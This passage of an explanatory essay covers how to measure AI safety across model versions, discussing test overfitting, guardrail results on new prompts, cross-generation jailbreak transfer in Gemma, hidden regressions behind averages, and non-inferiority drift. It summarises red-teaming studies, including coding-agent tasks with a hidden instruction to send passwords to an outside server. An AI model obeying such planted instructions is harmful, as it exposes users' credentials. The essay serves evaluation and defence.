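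The guarantee covers the worst case and requires a very large number of items. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, an error of at most five points and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula gives about 55 million. Dwork and colleagues preferred simple constants to the tightest ones, so fewer may be enough in practice. Patching would also use up the budget quickly. In the worked example, the test shows 2.6% after the first patch while fresh items show 10.4%, and the gap stays wide after every later patch. Thresholdout would reveal the problem at once, but each answer that did so would use one unit of the budget.

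Both proofs assume that developers learn about the hidden data only through the figures the algorithm releases. If engineers read the failed prompts and train the model on them, they learn far more than a score, so neither guarantee applies.

### Why image tests survived ten years of reuse

Reusing a test sometimes does much less harm than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used to test image-recognition models for almost ten years. They took new pictures from the original sources, followed the original selection procedures as closely as they could, and tested models from that period on 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

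Every model did worse on the new pictures, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The newest models generally lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting their models ever more closely to the old pictures. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

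To explain the drop, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts. Let S be the old test and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the wider populations of pictures that each represents. If L is a model's error rate, then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracketed term is the adaptivity gap, the effect of fitting models to the old test. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of the new pictures if they are harder or easier than the old ones. The third is chance, which on 10,000 pictures accounts for about one percentage point either way.

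The evidence points to the distribution gap. The team made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of pictures. All the labels were correct, and the versions differed only in how often human reviewers had picked the pictures as examples of their category. Average accuracy was about 14 points lower on the hardest version than on the easiest. The results don't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on the new test by about the same amount, because that would leave the models' ranking unchanged.

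This reassuring result may well not extend to patched safety failures. Image researchers used test scores to choose between designs, but they normally trained their models on other pictures. When developers patch a safety failure, they can train the model on the failed test items or close variants of them. The patch can also be very narrow, such as a filter that blocks one wording of a request but lets another through.

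A stable ranking is also less useful for safety, because a company deciding whether a product is safe enough to release needs to know its error rate. The model with the best score on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, so someone who trusted the old test to choose a model would have lost little. But that model's error rate was 17.1% on the old test and 27.8% on the new one.

There are also reasons for optimism. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test only to check whether a new entry scores well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. Developers who keep only patches with a large benefit may get some of the same protection, and patches trained on varied examples may work well beyond the test. The forerunner of the ImageNet study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), called for similar experiments on other tasks, including language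 modelling. For safety, the most informative experiment would be to rebuild a test that a company had patched against for several versions, then run all those versions on both the old and new items.

### Public and new safety prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safety classifiers, also known as guardrail models, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones, but did not follow any system through a series of patches. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Unlike in the image tests, the rankings changed on the new items. Among the nine models for which the paper gives both scores, Qwen3Guard-8B fell from first place to fifth, while LlamaGuard-3-1B rose from sixth to first, with 51.0% of the new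 prompts classified correctly.

Some of the published gaps are misleading because the public and new test sets contain different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, while 135 of the 145 new ones were harmful, so a model that lets almost everything through scores far better on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B has a published gap of 26 points, but the paper's totals imply that it caught similar shares of the harmful prompts in both sets, about 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. Qwen3Guard's gap does reflect a real drop in detection, from about 90% of the harmful public prompts to at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

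Even that difference doesn't prove overfitting. The new prompts may be harder, because they put requests in a plausible professional setting, whereas the public ones tend to state their purpose openly. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, one new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), which many reviewers would allow. Young acknowledges that he can't tell how much of the difference comes from memorised test items and how much from the change in the kind of prompt. The results do show that a guardrail's score on public prompts can be a very poor guide to how it handles others.

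### Old attacks on new versions of Gemma

A permanent test built from prompts that once broke a model may reveal little about the next version, as Mitra (2026) shows in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. He studied four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. For each one, an automated search started from 400 known harmful requests and looked for varied jailbreaks. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged the answers. A jailbreak succeeded if the answer was harmful and not a refusal, a stricter rule than in the study's first version.

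Mitra ran each search three times with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine its random choices. The success rates below are averages over the three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Generation | Parameters | Attacks that succeeded | Cybercrime only | Misinformation only | Original requests, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 70.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
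| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 47.2% | 16.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 83.3% | 79.6% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 1.9% | 52.8% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than either Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, so the models did not become steadily safer. Its lowest result (32.9%) was above the highest for Gemma 2 (30.6%) and Gemma 4 (14.8%). But three runs per model are too few to establish statistical significance. The six results from any two models can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits separate the high results completely from the low ones. Even the clearest possible difference would therefore arise by chance one time in ten (p = 0.10). The original requests also worked most often on Gemma 3, which gives the finding some support.

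Mitra then replayed the attacks from each generation on the other three, and only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded. These percentages include attacks that had failed on the model they came from, so the fair comparison is with the 12.3% to 33.7% of attacks that succeeded on their own generation. Gemma 4 was the most resistant, at 1.4% to 2.8%.

Attacks rarely transferred between older and newer Gemma models in either direction. Patching by Google could explain why old attacks failed on newer models, but nobody could have patched Gemma 1 in 2024 against an attack found on Gemma 4. Most of the attacks seem to have been specific to one model, so a changed model can resist an old attack without being any safer.

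Attacks from other generations succeeded on Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, but a new search found a success rate of 33.7%. A developer who replayed only the Gemma 2 collection would have seen the success rate fall from 19.0% to between 4.5% and 6.7% and wrongly concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer.

The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. A larger model labelled as harmful only 34 of the 46 answers it was given that the judge had labelled harmful. Across the sample of 52 answers, agreement on harmfulness was only slightly better than chance. The generations also differ in size, and Gemma 3 was the first that could process images, so Mitra can't say what made Gemma 3 easier to attack.

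### Keeping a test informative

Developers still need the test items that earlier versions failed, because a later update can undo a patch. A regression set is a permanent collection of these items, which the developer runs on every new version. It is meant to catch known problems that return, so a developer shouldn't publish its result as an estimate of the failure rate. That estimate has to come from a fresh test set.

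Even a small fresh set can show that the old one has stopped being informative. After the first patch in the worked example, 300 old items would produce about eight failures and 300 fresh ones about 31. Measuring the slow rise in the actual failure rate takes many more items. A developer would need about 3,800 fresh items for each of the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 12%. Running both versions on the same items reduces that number, because differences in difficulty between items then matter less.

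Once engineers have read the failures on fresh items and fixed them, those items belong in the regression set and the developer needs new ones. At 3,800 items per release, monthly releases would require more than 45,000 a year for each kind of failure, and people have to write and check them. Each new set may also be harder or easier than the last. The 14-point spread between three versions of the ImageNet test shows how large such accidental differences can be. A developer therefore can't simply read the results of successive sets as a trend.

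Test makers can avoid most of this problem by writing a large pool of items at the outset and drawing every set from it at random. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test for chatbots that works this way. MLCommons, the industry association that runs the test, drew a practice set and an official set of 12,000 prompts each from the same pool. Developers can obtain the practice set, but the official one is confidential, and reserve prompts can be rotated into it. Because the two sets differ only by chance, a model that does clearly better on the practice prompts has almost certainly been fitted to them. At a failure rate of around 1%, a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point would raise suspicion.

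The design has drawbacks. MLCommons also keeps the exact make-up of its grader secret, because a developer could otherwise use the grader as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe product. Outsiders therefore can't fully check how the grader works. A fixed pool of prompts goes out of date as people find new ways to misuse chatbots, and adding new prompts brings back the problem of unequal difficulty. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) still listed as future work the development of systematic safety tests that change over time.

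Limiting how often developers can query a hidden test set makes it last longer. Kaggle restricts how often entrants can submit and, to some extent, how many digits of the score they see, but its usual rounding to five decimal places is far too fine to stop the attack that Blum and Hardt describe. A limit also has to cover the whole organisation, because ten teams in one company that share their results are much like one entrant with ten accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts that one entrant holds.

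Such limits slow repair, because an engineer who sees only that a version failed 3% of the hidden items doesn't know which requests it failed on and has to look for similar failures elsewhere. The items are also hard to keep secret when a model runs on the developer's own servers, since an outside evaluator has to send it the hidden prompts and the developer can then record them. The evaluator must either trust the developer not to use them or replace the set after a single test.

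## Averages that conceal losses

A fresh test set avoids overfitting, but an average over it can still hide a decline. Items that the old version handled safely may fail under the new one, while repairs elsewhere keep the total level. Each newly failing item is an item-level regression. If "losses" are the item-level regressions and "repairs" are the items that only the old version fails, then

failures now = failures before − repairs + losses.

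Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 100 concern self-harm. If a model fails ten fewer items after an update, the update could have fixed ten failures and caused no new ones, or fixed 40 and caused 30. The overall score would be the same in both cases, even if all 30 new failures were on self-harm items.

| Group | Items | Failures before | Repairs | Losses | Failures now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
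| Self-harm | 100 | 2 (2%) | 0 | 25 | 27 (27%) |
| Everything else | 900 | 58 (6.4%) | 40 | 5 | 23 (2.6%) |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 40 | 30 | 50 (5%) |

The developer would report that the overall failure rate improved from 6% to 5%, although the system now fails on more than a quarter of the self-harm items. This is subgroup masking, in which an average conceals a decline in one group. It can happen because each group affects the average only in proportion to its share of the test. Here, worse results on the self-harm items raise the overall failure rate by 2.5 percentage points, but better results on the other items lower it by 3.5.

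### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers first studied such losses in image recognition, where they call them negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test pictures correctly, but they differed on 10.4%. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore introduce new mistakes on about 5.2% of the pictures and correct as many. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one produced new mistakes on 3%.

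Yan and colleagues also reduced negative flips by penalising the new model during training for departing from the old model's output, with extra weight on pictures the old model had classified correctly. When they retrained one type of network, this cut negative flips from 6.4% of pictures to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to attacks, counting the inputs on which the old model resisted manipulation but the new one did not.

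Published rates of negative flips are not always comparable, because papers calculate them differently. Yan and colleagues divide the number of flips by the number of test items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of items the old version got right. The 30 losses in the example are 3.0% by the first method and 3.2% by the second. On a test where the old version got only 40% right, the second figure would be two and a half times the first.

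Sheng and Lu studied updates to small open language models. They tried to predict which answers an update would spoil from how confident each version was and how much the two versions' outputs differed. The best predictor varied with the task and the update, so developers can't yet rely on a general warning sign and still need to run both versions on the same items.

### The paired comparison of two versions

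With results for each item, a developer can use McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Items that both versions pass or both fail add equally to the two scores, so only the items whose result changed can show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each changed item is as likely to be a repair as a loss, like the toss of a coin. For b repairs and c losses, the test statistic is

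z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (40 − 30)/√70 ≈ 1.2.

A value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual. With 70 coin tosses, an imbalance at least as large as 40 to 30 occurs roughly a quarter of the time, so the test gives no good evidence that the overall failure rate changed. It doesn't show that the rate stayed the same either, because the 95% interval for the change runs from 2.6 points better to 0.6 points worse.

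The test also can't show where the losses occurred. The self-harm items had 25 losses and no repairs, which gives z = −5. If losses and repairs were equally likely, the chance that all 25 changes would be losses is about one in 34 million. The other items had 40 repairs and 5 losses, which gives z = 5.2. The overall result looks like chance only because these two very large changes nearly cancel.

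*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that, across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the paired test needs fewer items than the usual unpaired formula gives, by a median factor of 2.15.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided McNemar's test to check whether more efficient ways of running a model make it less accurate. Storing part of Llama-3.1 8B's working memory at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.79 points on 25,282 items, far more than chance would explain. Another compressed version changed the result on 8.7% of items without reducing accuracy, so a large number of changed results is not in itself evidence of a decline.

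Results on some test items change even when the model stays the same. Kübler and colleagues reran the same model, then ran it on different software, on one processor instead of eight, and on older hardware. Even with random word choice turned off, 1.3% to 2.8% of the results changed, because tiny rounding differences can build up until the model outputs a different word.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping items whose result rarely changes. For one large test, they identified such items by running the original model ten times with some randomness, and removed almost half the items. Dropping such items is riskier in a safety test. A new failure on an item the old version always passes would be an item-level regression, and running only the old version can't show which such items an update will break.

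### Repeated sampling of commercial models

A single run of each version isn't enough to distinguish a real loss from random variation in the answers. If a model fails an item with probability p both before and after an update, the chance that it passes the first time and fails the second is (1 − p)p. Suppose a test has 120 items that the model fails half the time and 880 that it never fails. With no real change, the test would show, on average, 60 failures in each run, with 30 apparent repairs and 30 apparent losses between runs. The 30 losses in the worked example could therefore all be noise if they were spread over the test, but they can't all be noise when 25 of them are in one group that had no repairs.

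Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, dealt with this by asking each question 50 times. In July and August 2026, they tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers may have to move between as OpenAI retires older models. They used 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 tasks that test whether a model follows precise instructions. They kept all settings the same except the model's name and collected 135,000 answers in total.

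Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of counts. Because testing hundreds of items produces many false alarms, they adjusted the significance threshold so that only about 5% of the items flagged in each comparison should be false alarms.

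They then checked how often the procedure would classify items as changed by chance. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from two models, split them at random into two sets of 50 and ran the classification again. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison. In at least 95% of these rounds, no item counted as changed.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
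|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

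All nine comparisons contained both gains and losses. In the six where the average improved, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse. Some losses on the instruction tasks involved only format. The 3.9-point fall from GPT-5.5 to Sol almost disappeared under a scoring rule that ignored small differences in layout.

Xu and Wu also checked what a single run would have found by drawing one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model. The nine comparisons contained 202 reliable losses. In the single answers, 87 of these went from right to wrong, 105 showed no change and ten went from wrong to right. Another 88 items went from right to wrong but were not reliable losses. A developer who ran each version once would have missed more than half of the reliable losses, and about half of the losses it did see would not have been reliable.

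*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier study of small open models, found a similar pattern with weaker evidence. Cacioli asked each of 2,000 questions ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall but did worse in physics, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but did worse in law. The 254 questions on which Qwen got worse could be due to chance, because shuffling the version labels at random could produce as many as 299.

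Neither study tested safety. Xu and Wu also chose tests on which the models' answers varied, so their percentages would probably be lower on a test that the models nearly always pass. Their threshold is too high to detect rare but serious failures. If a model went from no harmful answers in 50 attempts to five, the change would meet neither condition, even though one in ten users who made that request would now get a harmful answer.

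Some evidence on safety from coding agents is more reassuring. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks that contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send passwords to an outside server. Automatic checks established whether the harm actually occurred. The team ran each task four times in several programming tools and compared two versions of a model only on tasks that both could complete without the trap.

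The update from Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.8-27B eliminated harm in 310 of 812 combinations of task and tool and introduced it in five. The update from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 eliminated harm in 227 of 719 combinations and introduced it in seven. Both updates made the models much safer, and the averages concealed few losses. Xu and Wu measured much smaller changes in average score, which leave more room for gains and losses to cancel.

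### Eight models tested with text and images

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports opposite changes within one safety test. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts designed to obtain help with illegal or unethical acts, or with disinformation. Half combined text with an image and the other half were text-only equivalents, so differences between the halves should reflect the image rather than the topic. The researchers gave the prompts to four models and later to their successors, and people rated how harmful each answer was. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that obtained a harmful answer.

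| Models | All prompts | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

Ford and colleagues give the changes in attack success rate for the GPT models as +8% overall, +18% with images and −4% with text only. These are percentage points, based on the rates in the table. In relative terms, attacks with images became three times as successful, while text-only attacks became about 13% less successful. A developer that tested only text would have reported a small improvement.

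The paper gives conflicting success rates for GPT-4o, however. The table above comes from its appendix, but its main text gives 6.7% with images and 4.3% with text only. If the main-text figures were right, text-only attacks would have become about six times as successful with GPT-5, and neither kind of prompt would show an improvement. The appendix figures seem more reliable because, in the team's statistical model of the ratings, GPT-4o's answers to text-only prompts were much more harmful than its answers to prompts with images. That fits the appendix rates (30% with text only, 9% with images) but not those in the main text. Both sets of figures show a large rise for prompts with images.

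That 18-point rise is also far too large to be chance. If each prompt counts as an independent trial, with 363 of each kind, the rise is more than six standard errors. The 4-point fall on text is just over one, so it could easily be chance. Qwen's 2-point rise on text, which its overall improvement conceals, could easily be chance too.

Harm scores for GPT and Claude probably rose partly because the newer models from both companies refused less often, and raters gave outright refusals the lowest harm score. A model that refused everything would have got a perfect score, though the harmful answers are still harmful. Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, so a change of graders may also have affected the results.

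### Weighting failures by severity

Like any failure rate, the attack success rate ignores severity, and so does the paired comparison, which lets one repair cancel one loss. A developer can instead give each failure a weight for its severity and compare the totals:

change in harm = sum of the weights of the losses − sum of the weights of the repairs.

In the worked example, let a self-harm failure have weight w and any other failure weight 1. The change in harm is 25w + 5 − 40, which is positive when w is greater than 1.4. Anyone who considers a self-harm failure more than 1.4 times as bad as a typical other failure should conclude that the update made the system worse, despite the better score.

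People will disagree about the right weights, and a developer could choose them to get the result it wants. Publishing the break-even value, here 1.4, lets readers apply their own judgement. Averaging severity ratings numbered 1 to 5 also involves a choice of weights, because it gives the step from "not at all harmful" to "mildly harmful" the same weight as the step from "very" to "extremely" harmful. Ford and colleagues avoided this in their main analysis by using only the order of the ratings.

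For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI partly avoids the need for weights by reporting improvements in high-severity scenarios as well as on difficult requests in general.

### Choosing which groups to report

The most common breakdown of results is by type of harm, and it reveals mixed changes. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, the share of acceptable answers rose in most categories, for example from 72.0% to 80.0% on non-violent crime. On extremism it fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance even on a test of 1,000 prompts.

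A regression may appear only in prompts that belong to two categories at once. OpenAI found GPT-5.1 "generally on par" with its predecessors on prompts with images, but the version that reasons before answering had got worse on self-harm prompts with images. Averages over all image prompts or all self-harm prompts might not have shown this decline.

Safety results should be reported separately for each language because safety training in one language may not carry over to another. Ford and colleagues tested only American English, but they cite work by Derner and Batistič, who found that attacks succeeded much more often when the harmful text appeared as an image in a language with little training data. A decline in such a language barely changes the overall score if the language makes up a small share of the test. For example, if 2% of a test is in Swahili and the failure rate in Swahili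 triples from 5% to 15%, the overall rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

The length of a conversation matters because some warning signs of suicide or violence emerge only over several messages. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to recognise these signs, but a test made of single prompts can't show whether an update has weakened this ability. By contrast, OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 mainly on very long conversations that already contained bad answers from earlier models, so the results may be a poor guide to how the model handles a first message.

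### False alarms and how to limit them

Examining many groups raises the risk of false alarms, just as comparing many model families does. With 20 independent groups, no real change and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Groups can also become too small to measure reliably. Combining 12 types of harm, ten languages and three lengths of conversation gives 360 groups, so a test of 1,000 items would average fewer than three per group.

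Statisticians have several corrections for the false alarms that come from testing many groups. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of groups, so with 20 groups a result needs a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Xu and Wu used, is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The developer sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (its position)/k, and flags it and all those before it.

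Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to reach one verdict across many groups:

- The pooled test combines all the changed items and works best when a decline affects most groups. It would find nothing in the worked example, which has more repairs than losses.
- The max-drop test looks at the group with the strongest evidence of decline. A simulation in which every changed item is a coin toss shows how strong that evidence would be by chance. This test would easily detect the self-harm losses.
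- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the groups' p-values. It falls between the other two in its sensitivity to a decline in one group or in many.

They suggest raising an alarm if any of the three finds a decline at the 5% level, which could increase the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%.

The losses in the worked example would remain significant under any of these corrections, but smaller ones might not. In a group with no repairs, five losses are enough for significance at the uncorrected 5% level, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, nine are needed. So an update could make the responses to eight self-harm items unsafe and repair none without triggering an alarm.

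Missing a real decline in safety will often do more harm than a false alarm, which may only require another test. A developer can therefore name a few critical groups in advance, test them without a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and repeat any worrying result on fresh items from the same group. If there were 20 groups and none had really changed, testing each at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average, and a second test at the same level would clear it 19 times out of 20.

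Small groups need more items, whichever correction the developer uses. If a group has 20 items and its failure rate rises from zero to 15%, the developer can expect about three losses, too few to pass even the uncorrected threshold. With 100 items, the same rise would produce about 15 losses, enough to pass the threshold corrected for all 360 groups.

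## Small declines that add up over many versions

A decline can also stay hidden when each update raises the failure rate by less than a test can detect and the developer compares each version only with the one before. Every comparison then looks acceptable, even though the small increases add up over many versions.

### Twelve half-point steps

Suppose that a system fails on 2% of items and that each of 12 updates adds half a percentage point, so that it ends at 8%. The developer tests every version on 1,000 fresh items of equal difficulty. To compare two versions with failure rates p and q, it divides the difference by its standard error:

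z = (q − p)/√[p(1 − p)/1,000 + q(1 − q)/1,000].

| Updates so far | Failure rate | z against the previous version | z against the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0.63 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.53 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 8.0% | 0.42 | 6.2 |

These are typical values, and real measurements would scatter around them. The value for the first step is far below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and a real measurement would cross that threshold only about one time in nine. Later steps are even harder to detect because the measured failure rate varies more by chance as it rises. Over all 12 updates, the developer should expect about one alarm, which it could easily dismiss as chance. A comparison with the first version would typically cross the threshold at the third update and make the decline clear by the sixth.

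The developer would need about 13,800 items for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first step on its own. It can detect the decline with the tests it already runs by keeping the first version as a reference.

### What a non-inferiority margin permits

Failing to find a significant decline is weak evidence that there is none if the test is small, because a small test would usually miss one. In a non-inferiority test, the developer starts by assuming that the new version is worse by at least a chosen margin, δ, and passes it only if the data rule this out. In practice, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the failure rate has to be below δ.

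Showing that an update hasn't raised the failure rate by more than a chosen margin takes a lot of data. If the true failure rate stays at 2%, a developer needs about 3,100 test items per version for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of one percentage point, and about 12,300 with a margin of half a point. Developers with small tests therefore have a reason to choose wide margins.

An update can pass even if it reduces safety by almost δ. After k updates, the total loss could approach k × δ, so a one-point margin permits a loss of up to 12 points over 12 updates, twice the loss in the example. Given enough data, all 12 half-point declines would correctly pass under the rule.

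According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, American and European drug regulators set two limits on the margin and apply the narrower. The new drug should keep a good part of the standard drug's benefit, typically at least half, and the loss should be no larger than is clinically acceptable.

The "at least half" limit can loosen over successive updates if its reference point changes. Suppose a model without safeguards fails on 10% of items and the first released version fails on 2%, a benefit of 8 points. To keep half of that benefit, the next version must fail on no more than 6%. But if the developer recalculates the limit from each new version, and each version fails as often as its limit allows, the limit rises to 8% and then 9%. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends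 tying margins at least partly to the original trials against placebo, which would prevent this.

Careless testing also makes non-inferiority easier to show. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, explains that a trial unable to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one may find no difference and so appear to prove non-inferiority. The European medicines regulator suggests adding a placebo group where possible. An AI developer could similarly include a version it knows to be unsafe, such as one with weakened safety training, and check that the test detects the difference.

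Mix-ups between the groups have a similar effect. If just 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. An evaluator could have the same problem if some requests reach the wrong version of a model. Grading errors also make differences look smaller. If a grader catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, a true increase of 1.2 percentage points in the failure rate looks like an increase of 0.9, which is inside a one-point margin.

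### Bio-creep in medicine

Statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for testing the next one. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the concern about stents and artificial valves, whose manufacturers may test each generation only against earlier ones.

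Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of drug trials and found that bio-creep was rare except when the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next. For example, an antibiotic becomes easier to match once bacteria begin to resist it. The equivalent for AI would be a test or a mix of users that changes between releases.

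Whether small losses accumulate also depends on which updates developers propose. If updates are as likely to improve safety as to reduce it, gains offset many of the losses. Losses add up when the same pressure repeatedly leads to updates that tend to reduce safety. For example, a developer trying to cut costs might compress a model, send more requests to a cheaper one and then loosen a filter.

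One way to avoid the problem is to test all the options together. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this for treatment length by comparing all the lengths in one trial. If researchers instead tested ever shorter courses one after another, comparing each with the last one that passed, the cure rate could gradually fall.

### Approval rules for medical software

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers of medical software make planned updates without a new review each time. Diagnostics World News (2019) reported that the risks included undetected degradation that creates "a mismatch between true and reported performance".

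The proposal did not specify how a manufacturer should decide which updates to approve. Three biostatisticians, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, compared several possible rules. They start from a definition of an acceptable update. A product has K measures of performance, called endpoints, on which higher is better. If m₁(v), …, m_K(v) are the scores of version v and ε₁, …, ε_K are the margins, then replacing v with w is acceptable when

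mₖ(w) ≥ mₖ(v) − εₖ for every k, and mₖ(w) > mₖ(v) for at least one k.

The new version must be non-inferior on everything and better on something. This is stricter than a plain non-inferiority test, yet two acceptable updates in a row can still leave a product worse on every endpoint. One of the authors' examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. It had a sensitivity of 87% (the share of patients with a blockage that it flagged) and a specificity of 89% (the share without one that it cleared). With margins of five points, the following invented updates would both be acceptable:

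| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 89% | |
| Update 1 | 83% | 90% | −4 and +1 |
| Update 2 | 84% | 86% | +1 and −4 |

Update 2 is three points worse than the original on both measures, so a direct comparison between them would have ruled it out.

The policies that Feng, Emerson and Simon compare differ mainly in the choice of reference version:

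- Reset compares a proposal with the last approved version.
- Baseline compares it with the first version.
- BAC compares it with every version approved so far, and limits the bad approval count from which it takes its name.
- BABR makes the same comparisons as BAC but limits a ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements.

For reference, they also include Blind, which approves everything, and Fixed, which never updates the product.

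An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one version approved earlier. This definition covers both bio-creep and ordinary testing errors. The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals within a window of W time points, such as the last 15 months.

BAC keeps this number below a limit α by treating α as an error budget. The significance levels of the tests in the window may not add up to more than α. A test at the 1% level uses 0.01 of the budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. With α = 0.2 and 15 tests sharing the budget equally, each gets a level of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under Reset. For a simple one-sided comparison, the stricter level requires about 50% more data to give the same chance of approving a good update.

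Comparing a proposal with every approved version doesn't use up more of the budget. BAC makes the comparisons in order, starting with the oldest version, and stops at the first one the proposal fails. A bad proposal is approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the test's significance level, however many comparisons follow.

BABR is meant for manufacturers who can tolerate an occasional setback if the product improves overall. It designates an approved version as a benchmark when tests show it to be better than the previous benchmark on every endpoint. The bad approval ratio is

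bad approvals in the window / (1 + new benchmarks in the window).

Each new benchmark frees more of the error budget for later tests. BABR limits the number of false benchmarks in the same way. The ratio counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

All these tests use data collected after the manufacturer has proposed the version, so the manufacturer can't have fitted the version to that data. BAC and BABR can test the data several times as it accumulates, using thresholds adjusted for the repeated testing.

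### The simulations

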